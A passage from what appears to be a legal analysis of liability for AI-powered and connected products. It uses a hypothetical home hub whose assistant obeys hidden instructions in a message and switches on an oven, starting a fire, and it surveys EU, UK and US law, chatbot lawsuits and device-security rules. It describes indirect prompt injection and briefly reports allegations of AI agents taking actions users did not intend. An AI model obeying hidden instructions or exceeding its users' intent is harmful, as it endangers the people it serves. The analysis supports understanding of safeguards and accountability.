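Article 6 lists the only types of damage that the directive covers. The resident's €300,000 for injury qualifies, including medical bills and lost earnings, though compensation for pain depends on national law. The €80,000 for property also qualifies, except for the hub itself and anything the resident used only for work. The directive adds a new category for the destruction or corruption of data, which covers the €5,000 if the data were not for professional use. Under the recitals, someone who can restore the data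 free of charge from a backup has not necessarily lost any money.

The list does not include pure economic loss, so the directive does not cover the €15,000 that went to the fraudster. The resident could recover up to €385,000 of the €400,000 under the directive, and would need contract law, banking rules or another national claim for the rest.

Injury now expressly includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. This matters most for products that talk, because they can harm people mainly through words. A child who develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder may have a claim if the family can show that a talking toy caused it, but being upset by the toy is not enough.

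The directive also drops the €500 that the 1985 rules deducted from claims for property damage. A household that loses €50 of property through a security flaw now has a claim in principle, and Article 5 lets a representative sue on behalf of many people. Only natural persons can claim, so a hotel company whose rooms burn down because of a smart speaker must rely on another branch of law.

### Can the claimant prove it?

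The burden of proof stays with the claimant, but Article 10 lightens it with several presumptions, all of which the company may rebut.

A court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as the directive requires, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A hub that turns on an oven at three in the morning looks similar, but the integrator could argue that the hub followed the instructions in a message exactly.

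The most important presumption for connected products arises when the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement. Suppose the law bans shared factory passwords, the hub has one, and an intruder uses it to turn on the oven, which starts a fire. The claimant only has to prove the breach, and the court presumes the defect. The court also presumes causation, because a fire started remotely by an intruder is typical of the damage that such a defect causes. If a short circuit in the hub's plug had started the fire, the password would be irrelevant, because the ban is meant to prevent a different risk.

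This presumption links strict liability to statutes that impose design duties. The resident can rely on a breach of those statutes in court even if no regulator ever fines the integrator for it. The link is weaker for indirect prompt injection, because it may be hard to identify a specific requirement that the hub failed to meet.

The claimant also needs evidence, most of which the companies hold. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The resident might ask for the hub's activity records, the version of the model running that night, and the results of any tests with hidden instructions. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present material such as machine logs in an understandable form. The company can request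 evidence in return, such as the resident's messages.

### A model that won't repeat itself

Language models often give different answers to the same input. Suppose an expert sends the hidden message to an identical hub 1,000 times, and the assistant switches on the appliance 40 times. The integrator's lawyer will say that the message fails 96% of the time.

The test results help the claimant even though the attack usually fails, because the court needs to know how likely it is that the message, and not something else, turned on the appliance that night. If the message works 4% of the time and the resident leaves the appliance on by mistake one night in 1,000, the message is 40 times as likely to be the cause. If those are the only two explanations, the probability that the message was responsible is about 98%.

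If the developer has replaced the model since the fire, the expert can't test the version that the hub used. The resident still has the message, the fire investigator's findings and the published experiments by Nassi and colleagues, which together should make the claim plausible. If the integrator has the records and refuses to disclose them, the court presumes a defect.

If nobody kept any records, the presumption probably doesn't arise, because Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The same is true if the developer has the records and the resident has sued only the integrator. A company that stores little may therefore be better off at this stage, unless another law required it to keep the records.

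Under Article 10, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely but, despite any disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical complexity. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of difficulty and do not require the claimant to explain how the AI system works.

The second condition limits how much the presumption helps. In Ireland, a claimant already only has to show that a fact is more likely than not, so if "likely" means the same thing, the presumption adds almost nothing. A German judge normally has to be convinced to a degree that silences reasonable doubt, so the presumption could let a claimant there win a case that would otherwise fail. The directive does not define "likely", and courts in different countries may interpret it differently.

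The presumption also does not help a victim whose password could equally have leaked from any of three products, because no single manufacturer is likely to have caused the leak.

### What can the company say in its defence?

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it placed the product on the market. This defence is reasonable for a kettle that an electrician later rewired badly. Article 11 removes it when the defect comes from software, an update, the lack of an update needed for safety, a connected digital service or a substantial modification, and that cause was within the manufacturer's control.

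Control covers changes that the manufacturer makes or permits someone else to make, and it lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The hub's integrator can't escape liability by showing that the fault came with the developer's latest model, because the integrator agreed to use a model that the developer updates. Owners of the Kumma bear could choose among several models, but FoloToy had decided which models to offer.

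The directive makes a company pay for the harm if it could have closed a dangerous gap and didn't, but it does not oblige anyone to issue updates. It also sets no support period, so a company may still be liable for harm after its promised end date for updates, although a clear end date might reduce the safety that people are entitled to expect. An integrator could avoid having control, and so restore the defence, by selling a hub that it can't update. But a connected hub that nobody can repair may well be defective when it is sold.

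The *development-risk defence* protects a company that proves nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The company's own knowledge and budget are irrelevant. In a 1997 case the Court of Justice held that the test refers to the most advanced knowledge available, as long as it was accessible. The court's adviser had suggested, for example, that a European manufacturer might not be expected to find research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal.

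Indirect prompt injection is far less obscure, because researchers have described it online in English. The integrator might still argue that nobody could have found the particular wording that fooled its hub. An English court considered a similar argument in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a case under the 1985 rules brought by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify which bags did. The judge rejected the defence because the risk itself was known.

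On that reasoning, a company that knows its model sometimes obeys hidden text can't use its failure to predict when this will happen as a defence. The defence would cover only kinds of failure that nobody had yet identified. Even that protection may not last, because Article 11 also refers to knowledge during the period of control. If researchers publish a new attack two years after the sale, while the integrator can still send updates, the integrator will find it hard to argue that the weakness could not have been discovered.

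Member states may refuse companies this defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products under the 1985 rules. Article 18 lets states keep such measures if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. It also lets them add new ones for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies them. Two people with the same model of hub and the same kind of fire could therefore get different results in different countries.

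Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the victim's compensation, so the company can't owe less by blaming the criminal who sent the message or by arguing that the crime broke the chain of causation. The victim's own fault can reduce it, for example if the resident ignored repeated requests to install a security update. Article 15 prevents the company from excluding its liability in its terms and conditions.

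### Which countries have adopted it?

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive, and at least four of the 27 have done so. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by September. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, voted on the government's bill on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed it, according to the coalition press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). From 9 December, consumers in Germany can claim for harm from apps and AI systems and for lost data, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

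Austria will miss the deadline. Januschewsky reports that the consultation on its draft closed on 12 November and that the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

EU member states often adopt directives late. In September 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against nearly all of them over several other directives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). The proceedings begin with a letter of formal notice, which gives the government two months to reply, and they do not compensate victims.

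If a state misses the deadline for adopting the directive, a victim there generally can't use it against a company. In the leading case, decided in 1994, Paola Faccini Dori wanted to cancel a correspondence course. An EU directive gave customers like her the right to cancel, but Italy hadn't adopted it, and the Court of Justice held that she couldn't enforce it against the company that sold the course. National courts must still interpret their existing law in line with a directive as far as the wording of that law allows.

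An Austrian resident is left with the old product liability act, which covers physical things. The hub counts, but a stand-alone app probably doesn't, and a judge probably couldn't read the new presumptions into the old text. The resident normally can't choose German law instead, because EU rules usually apply the law of the victim's home country if the product was marketed there. The remaining option is to sue the state. In 1996, in a case about German holidaymakers whose tour operators had gone bankrupt, the Court of Justice held that failing to adopt a directive on time is a serious enough breach to make a state pay. The resident would have to show that the directive would have brought compensation, which could mean arguing the hub case again, against the government.

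### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom still uses the 1985 model, which it adopted in the Consumer Protection Act 1987 and kept after leaving the EU. The act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", and it is uncertain whether software counts. In a 1996 case about a faulty program for a local council, an appeal judge suggested that a disk containing a bad program is defective goods but that a program supplied without a disk, as most now are, is not goods.

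The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that under English law, strict liability for harm from AI typically applies only where the AI is part of a tangible product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. The taskforce is backed by the Ministry of Justice, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, but its view does not bind courts. If courts follow it, the resident could bring a strict liability claim against the hub's integrator, but probably not against the developer of a model that the hub reaches over the internet.

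The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, identifies further problems with the act in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). Courts judge whether a product was defective when it was supplied, which suits a kettle better than a hub that changes with every update. The act's treatment of lost data is another weak point.

| Loss in the hub fire | EU directive | UK's 1987 act |
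|---|---|---|
| €300,000 for injury | Covered | Covered |
| €80,000 for property | Covered, except items used only for work | Covered if the property is mainly for private use and the loss exceeds £275 |
| €5,000 for personal data | Covered | Probably not covered |
| €15,000 sent to a fraudster | Not covered | Not covered |

British claimants also have to prove defect and causation without the directive's presumptions. English judges have disagreed about what a court should consider when deciding whether a product is defective. The judge in the hepatitis case refused to ask whether the suppliers could have avoided the infection. In later cases about artificial hips, judges took a more flexible approach that let them consider a product's benefits and costs, and the patients lost. An integrator would prefer the later approach, because it could then argue that constant requests for confirmation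 would make an assistant useless.

The Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. The provisional proposals in its *Product liability* would bring the act close to the EU directive. They would define software and AI systems as products however the supplier delivers them, and allow compensation for destroyed data. Where proof is exceptionally difficult, they would add a rebuttable presumption of defect and a way of sharing the risk between the parties. The existing defences would stay, with changes for digital products. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027. Parliament would still have to legislate.

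The UK government has also promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). The promise is one bullet point in a 166-page budget document and leaves open whether victims could sue.

Some EU product rules still apply in Northern Ireland. It is due to adopt the new directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. After that, someone in Belfast could have a claim over a faulty app where someone in London would not.

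## When is a company liable for carelessness or under American product law?

A Londoner hurt by a faulty app probably can't use strict liability, and neither can a hotel company whose rooms burn down because of a smart speaker. Both have to sue in negligence and prove that a company was careless. Americans can also sue under product liability law that is called "strict", but when they challenge a product's design, they usually have to argue about how reasonable the maker's choices were.

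### What a claimant has to prove

To succeed in negligence, a claimant must show that the company owed them a duty to take care, that it breached that duty by falling short of reasonable care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is a kind of damage the law compensates. English and American courts require roughly the same elements.

People injured by a product rarely have trouble showing that its manufacturer owed them a duty of care. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a car collapsed because one wheel's wooden spokes crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and sold the car to a dealer, not to MacPherson. New York's highest court held that Buick owed MacPherson a duty anyway, and that it should have inspected the wheel instead of trusting its supplier. An integrator that buys a model is in much the same position, except that it can test the model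 but can't look inside it for defects.

Hand's formula addresses breach. Companies often defend themselves by showing that nobody else in the industry takes the precaution either. Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs without working radios missed a weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible device. An integrator therefore can't defend itself just by showing that other hubs also act on messages without asking.

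To prove causation, the resident in the hub case must show that the hidden message probably led to the fire and that reasonable care would probably have prevented it. The resident clearly suffered damage, but owners of insecure devices often can't show any. After the 2015 demonstration that hackers could take over a Jeep Cherokee, buyers sued the carmaker and the entertainment system's supplier, claiming they had overpaid for vulnerable cars. In *Flynn v. FCA US* (2022), a federal appeals court ended the case because the buyers had produced no evidence that they had overpaid.

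### Where claims over weak security have failed

People who have no relationship with a company often fail to show that it owed them a duty of care. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), an impostor obtained credit cards in Kenneth Huggins's name and left the bills unpaid. Huggins sued the banks for failing to check who was applying. The Supreme Court of South Carolina expressed concern about identity theft but held that a bank owes no duty to someone who isn't its customer. The targets of the Mirai attacks would face the same argument, because they had never dealt with the companies that made the hijacked cameras.

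A company can also argue that the criminal, not its own carelessness, caused the harm. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the manufacturer of the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court held that the bombers' crime was unforeseeable and enough on its own to cause the injuries, so the manufacturer's conduct was not the legal cause.

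This defence is weaker when the company's fault was letting criminals in. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a crime doesn't excuse a company if the risk of that crime is what made its conduct careless. For example, fitting a weak lock is careless only because burglars might break in, and the same reasoning should apply to selling a hub that carries out instructions in strangers' messages.

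The third obstacle is the *economic loss rule*, which generally prevents people from recovering pure economic loss in negligence. In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, an English case from 1972, contractors cut a power cable and stopped a steel plant. The plant's owner recovered damages for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on it, but not for the lost profit on four more batches that it could not melt during the power cut.

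American courts have applied the rule to hacking. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), hackers stole data on about 2.4 million payment cards from a supermarket chain. The banks that issued the cards paid for replacements and refunded fraudulent purchases, then sued the chain for poor security. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim because the contracts that link banks and shops in the card networks already allocated such losses.

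The rule leaves claimants to rely on their contracts, and the fourth obstacle is that software licences commonly disclaim liability or cap it at the price of the program. In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software* (2000), a bug in bidding software caused a construction company to submit a bid that was $1.95 million too low. The Supreme Court of Washington enforced a licence term that limited the company's recovery to what it had paid for the program.

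Consumers have more protection than Mortenson did. A British trader can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. American courts presume that a limit on damages for injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. A licence also doesn't usually bind a guest or neighbour who never accepted it.

Courts do not apply these obstacles uniformly. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves took the personal data of 62,000 employees from a Pennsylvania hospital group and filed false tax returns in the employees' names. The state's supreme court held that an employer that collects such data must take reasonable care to protect it, that the thieves' crime did not remove this duty, and that the economic loss rule did not block the claim. The employees already had a relationship with the hospital group, which had required their data as a condition of their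 jobs.

For the hub fire, the resident could sue in negligence and, by proving carelessness, recover the €300,000 for injury and the €80,000 for property. Courts disagree about whether lost data counts as property damage, so recovery of the €5,000 is doubtful. The €15,000 that went to the fraudster is pure economic loss, so the resident would probably have to claim it under the contract with the integrator.

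### How strict is American strict liability?

After 1965, most American states adopted a section of the Restatement (Second) of Torts that made sellers liable for dangerously defective products even if they had taken all possible care. In 1998, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published a replacement, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. It distinguishes three kinds of defect.

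A *manufacturing defect* exists when a unit departs from its intended design, like one cracked bottle in a good batch. Liability for these is truly strict. A *warning defect* is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings. For a *design defect*, the claimant must show that a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that not using it made the product "not reasonably safe".

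The jury then has to weigh what the alternative would have cost against the harm it would have avoided, which is close to Hand's comparison of B with PL. The claim is still somewhat easier for the claimant than negligence, because they don't have to show what the engineers knew or who failed to do what, and a shop that sold the product may be liable too.

A model's bad answer looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect, because every copy of the model has the same weights and would be equally likely to give that answer. A claimant might still call it a manufacturing defect on the grounds that the developer never intended it. Under that theory, the claimant would not have to find an alternative design.

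States are free to reject the Restatement. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's supreme court gave claimants two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court later limited the first option to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Florida's supreme court declined to require an alternative design in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), although claimants may still offer one as evidence. The two best-known chatbot cases come from these two states, so neither will show whether a model's design would be found defective under the Restatement's stricter test.

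Claimants who don't need to prove an alternative design often present one anyway, because it helps persuade a jury. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver in Florida in 2019 was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and looked away to reach for a dropped phone. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing one person beside it and seriously injuring another. The claimants argued that Tesla designed Autopilot for motorways and could have restricted it to suitable roads, but let drivers use it on others.

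In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third at fault, leaving it owing about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla makes both the car and the software, so the jury didn't have to decide whether an integrator or a supplier was at fault.

### Is a different prompt an alternative design?

An integrator can make a product safer without retraining the model inside it. It can rewrite the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It can add a filter, a separate program that blocks certain inputs or answers. It can also remove one of the model's tools, such as the connection that lets it operate an oven, or require the user's approval before the model uses that tool. These measures all change how the product behaves, so each could reasonably count as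 a design.

Under the Restatement, a claimant doesn't need to build a finished product with the alternative design, because an expert's testimony that the design was practical can be enough. A new system prompt takes minutes to write, so the expert can install it on an identical hub and measure the results. The integrator's best reply is that the change would have made the hub less useful.

Suppose the 100,000 hubs together receive 2,000 messages with hidden instructions a year, and 4% of those messages switch on an appliance. If one in 40 of these incidents leads to a fire that causes €400,000 of harm, the hubs cause two fires and €800,000 of harm a year. The table compares four alternatives, with invented figures for how well each works, what it costs and how much annoyance it causes.

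| Alternative design | Hidden messages that still work | Harm avoided per year | Cost per year | Worth adopting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter system prompt, which wrongly refuses 100 requests per household | 1% | €600,000 | €500,000 | Just |
| Filter on incoming messages, which wrongly blocks 20 per household | 0.5% | €700,000 | €400,000 | Yes |
| Approval before the hub uses a heating appliance | 0.1% | €780,000 | €250,000 | Yes |
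| No control over heating appliances | 0% | €800,000 | €2,000,000 | No |

The claimant needs only one alternative that works, so the resident would choose the approval step. The stricter prompt passes only because each wrong refusal costs five cents in the example, and it would fail at seven. Real companies rarely publish figures like these, so the claimant would have to get them from the integrator's test results.

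Filters also make mistakes. The BBC's plush toy may have given its self-harm reply because it misheard words and triggered a safeguard that worked as designed. A company could use this example to argue that a more sensitive filter would frighten more children than it would help.

Removing a tool raises a different objection, that the result is no longer the same kind of product. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), passengers hurt in a Volkswagen minibus argued that an ordinary car would have protected their legs better. A federal appeals court rejected the comparison because the minibus had a short front to carry more people in less space. An integrator could similarly argue that a home hub that can't operate appliances is a different kind of product, but that argument would be harder to make about a teddy bear that can't discuss matches.

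The alternative must also have been likely to prevent the claimant's own accident. If a new prompt cuts the success rate of hidden messages from 4% to 1%, it would have stopped three out of four successful attacks, so there is a 75% chance that it would have prevented this fire. If it cuts the rate only to 2.5%, the chance is 37.5% and the claim fails. Small improvements that are worth making across thousands of products may therefore never help any claimant win.

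Many companies will change the prompt soon after an accident, as FoloToy did when it sent new safety rules to its bears. In federal courts, a claimant can't use such a change to prove that the earlier design was defective, because lawmakers didn't want to discourage repairs. The claimant can use it to show that the change was feasible if the company denies it. California's courts go further and allow the evidence in strict liability cases.

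### Is a chatbot a product?

None of this helps a claimant if the court decides that an AI system is a service or a form of speech. A federal judge in Orlando, Florida, addressed the question on 21 May in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months in intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters.

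The defendants argued that the app was a service. American courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, and for that reason have refused strict liability claims over violent video games. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product when a driver allegedly crashed because the app distracted him. The Orlando judge likewise treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

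Garcia's complaint objected both to what the characters said about sex and suicide and to the app's design. The app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. The judge reasoned that these design choices had made the harmful conversations possible. On the same reasoning, a claimant should base the claim on a missing filter rather than on the sentence it would have blocked.

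The judge also held that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, which was enough for a duty of care. The defendants' free-speech argument remained open, because the judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The ruling decided only whether the case could go ahead, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

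The claim against Google matters most for model developers. Character.AI's founders had worked on a Google chatbot before leaving to start the company, and Garcia alleged that Google supplied the underlying technology and computing power. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in building the component into the product and that integration causes the defect. The judge held that Google would not be a supplier if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to Google's published work. But Garcia also alleged shared intellectual property and cloud services without which the app could not have existed, and the judge let the claim proceed.

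Most developers are less involved than that. In an earlier case that the judge cited, designing car seats with the carmaker didn't count as taking a substantial part in integrating them. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of integrators through an API would argue that it does even less. The claimant could still argue that the model itself was defective.

Lawyers disagree about how much weight the ruling deserves. According to Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the tragic facts and the novelty of the technology left the judge unsure what to do. *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), from the legal publisher Chambers, instead treats the case as a natural extension of rulings against social media companies, in which courts focused on how the platforms work.

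The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no higher court will resolve the disagreement in this case. In October, Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Anyone who still has a claim against it must compete with its other creditors, which makes the argument against a solvent supplier more valuable.

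### Raine and the cases of 2026

The other leading case is against a developer that sells its own product. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family alleged that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm. If they prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that such a filter was impractical, though conversations about despair are harder to classify than requests for song lyrics.

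On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court combined *Raine* with 11 other suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused any challenge to the legal basis of the claims until a coordinating judge took over. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the claimants' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The court had not yet considered whether ChatGPT is a product.

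*Raine* relies on the consumer-expectation test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a University of Minnesota law journal article. OpenAI can argue that ordinary consumers have no settled expectations about such a new technology. The families can answer that anyone would expect a product not to coach a child towards suicide. According to the article, courts are unlikely to extend strict liability to language models, and the negligence claims will probably depend on causation.

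Several newer cases concern people who never used the product. A state suit concerns the death of a woman killed by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, and a federal suit concerns his own death. On 13 April 2026 the federal judge refused to pause the federal suit until the state suit was over, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The same day, a San Francisco judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked at his ex-girlfriend's request, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order shows that a court may protect a non-user from future harm, but it doesn't establish a right to compensation.

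OpenAI is using the traditional defences against such claims. It has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

That argument is weaker if the company had notice of the danger. Complaints over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege that OpenAI's systems flagged the attacker's account months earlier. They also allege that about 12 employees saw an imminent risk and that managers overruled them, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the families' law firm, Edelson. If these allegations are true, the shooting looks much less like the unforeseeable crime in the Oklahoma City case.

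None of these 2026 rulings involves a toy, speaker or other device with a language model inside, or a model that an attacker hijacked. The resident in the hub case would have to argue by analogy, but would have an easier case than the Raines in one respect, because the hub is a physical object and the harm came from something it did.

### How statutes help to prove fault

Under the doctrine of *negligence per se*, breaking a safety statute counts as a breach of duty if the statute aims to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm. The claimant then doesn't have to prove separately that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In the classic American case, *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man was killed in a collision while driving a buggy at night without the lights the law required. New York's highest court held that the omission was negligence in itself, not just evidence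 of negligence for a jury to weigh, though it still had to have contributed to the collision.

In California, violating a statute can create a presumption of negligence that the company can rebut. Four of the first eight ChatGPT suits use this theory, called negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The claimants' memorandum cites California's criminal laws on involuntary manslaughter and aiding suicide. Garcia relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child, and the Orlando judge let that claim proceed too.

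Device-security laws would fit the hub fire better, but California's expressly gives no private right to sue. An integrator sued for negligence per se would argue that the claim evades that exclusion. Under a parallel rule in the Restatement (Third), a product that violates a safety statute is defective with respect to the risks the statute targets.

Complying with a safety law helps a company less than violating one hurts it. Juries may treat compliance as evidence of care, but in most states they can still decide that the statutory minimum was too low. Texas goes further and presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable if it met a mandatory federal standard for the risk in question. That presumption does little to protect makers of connected household products, because few such standards cover the security of these products.

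Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers developers, integrators and deployers.

The law stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted by itself, but they can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another company. The hub's developer, for example, could argue that the integrator should have added an approval step. The barred defense would probably have failed anyway, since an AI system isn't a legal person that a court can hold responsible. The main benefit for claimants is that they don't have to spend time and money defeating it.

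### The Federal Trade Commission

American regulators can act on careless security without waiting for a victim to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against "unfair" business practices, which are those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. This test is again close to Hand's formula, but the FTC has to consider the harm to all consumers together, so many small losses can add up to a case that no single household would bring.

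The leading decision is *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015). Hackers broke into the hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took data on more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. According to the FTC, the user name and password for one hotel's system were both "micros", the name of the company that had supplied it. Wyndham argued that the agency's power didn't extend to cybersecurity and that nobody had told it what standard to meet. A federal appeals court disagreed on both points, and Wyndham settled later that year.

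The FTC had more difficulty with devices that nobody was known to have hacked. In 2017 it sued D-Link, a maker of routers and internet cameras, alleging that the cameras' software contained built-in passwords that owners couldn't change and that D-Link had left the private key for signing its software on a public website for about six months. A federal judge in California dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified anyone who had lost money or data, and the possibility of injury alone was not enough. The claims that D-Link had misled buyers about security went ahead.

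D-Link settled in 2019 and agreed to run a software security programme, which an outside assessor would check every two years for ten years. It paid no fine, and the owners of its cameras received no money. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's practice of going straight to federal court for refunds under one section of the act.

State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer protection laws and have begun to use them against AI companies. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for falsely claiming that its products were safe. The suits also allege that OpenAI's agents committed computer crimes that their users did not intend, and cite the company's admissions about an incident involving the model library Hugging Face.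 Iowa added a separate claim over how OpenAI tested its agents, and that claim is closer than the private suits to the kind of failure that started the fire in the hub case.

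## What do device-security laws require manufacturers to build in?

The Federal Trade Commission lost its unfairness claim against D-Link because it could not identify anyone harmed by the cameras' built-in passwords. Device-security laws make the insecure feature itself a violation, so a regulator can act before an intruder exploits it. The table lists the five laws that matter most for household products, roughly from least to most demanding.

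| Law | Start date | Who vouches for the product | Who enforces it | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB-327 | 1 January 2020 | Nobody | State and local government lawyers | The law names none |
| UK product security regime | 29 April 2024 | The manufacturer, in a signed statement | Office for Product Safety and Standards | £10m or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
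| Australia's smart-device rules | 4 March 2026 | The manufacturer, in a signed statement | Department of Home Affairs | None for breaching the standard |
| EU radio equipment rules | 1 August 2025 | The manufacturer, or an independent body | National authorities | Each member state sets its own |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest | The manufacturer, or an independent body for riskier products | National authorities | €15m or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

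### California's password law

California passed SB-327 in 2018, two years after the Mirai attacks. It covers any physical object that can connect to the internet, directly or through another device, and has an internet or Bluetooth address. The manufacturer must give the device a "reasonable security feature" that suits its function and the information it handles, and that protects the device and that information from unauthorised access.

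That wording is about as vague as the duty of care in negligence, but the law settles one common case. If people can log in to a device from outside the home network, it has a reasonable security feature when each unit comes with its own password or the owner must set a new one before first use. Meeting this password rule may not satisfy the whole duty, because the same provision keeps the general requirements in force. A prosecutor could argue that a camera with a unique password but an unencrypted video feed still breaks the law.

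California's SB-327 doesn't require manufacturers to sign or publish anything, and it has no rule on updates. It sets no fine of its own, so the state would probably have to seek penalties under general consumer law. Oregon adopted a similar law with the same start date.

### Three rules in Britain and Australia

The UK's rules come from a 2022 act and 2023 regulations, and they bind importers and retailers as well as manufacturers. According to the official guidance, *Regulations: consumer connectable product security*, they cover consumer products that can connect to the internet or another network. The rules exclude medical devices, smart meters, electric vehicle charge points and most laptops, but they do cover laptops for children under 14. In February 2025 the government also exempted cars and other motor vehicles, mainly because vehicle law already has security rules that are at least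 as strict.

Each unit must have its own password, or the owner must choose one. The manufacturer can't number the passwords in sequence or base them on public information. It must publish a way to report security flaws and state when the person reporting will get an acknowledgement and progress updates. It must also publish the support period with an end date, and it may later extend that period but not shorten it.

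The rule on support periods requires companies to publish an end date for updates but sets no minimum period. A company complies even if that date is one month after the sale and most people would keep the product for years. Because the rule is about information, a company that promises three years of updates and sends none would probably face a complaint about misleading consumers.

The manufacturer confirms all this in a *statement of compliance*, which must accompany the product and may be digital. The product doesn't need independent testing first. The Office for Product Safety and Standards can order a company to comply, to stop selling a product or to recall it, and can add up to £20,000 a day to a fine while a breach continues. The office says in its guidance that it will be "pragmatic and proportionate" and take account of how new the legislation is.

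Australia adopted the same three requirements under its Cyber Security Act 2024. Its rules exclude smartphones, tablets, computers, medical products and road vehicles. The department can issue compliance, stop and recall notices, and the responsible minister can publicly name a company that ignores a recall notice.

### The EU's radio equipment rules

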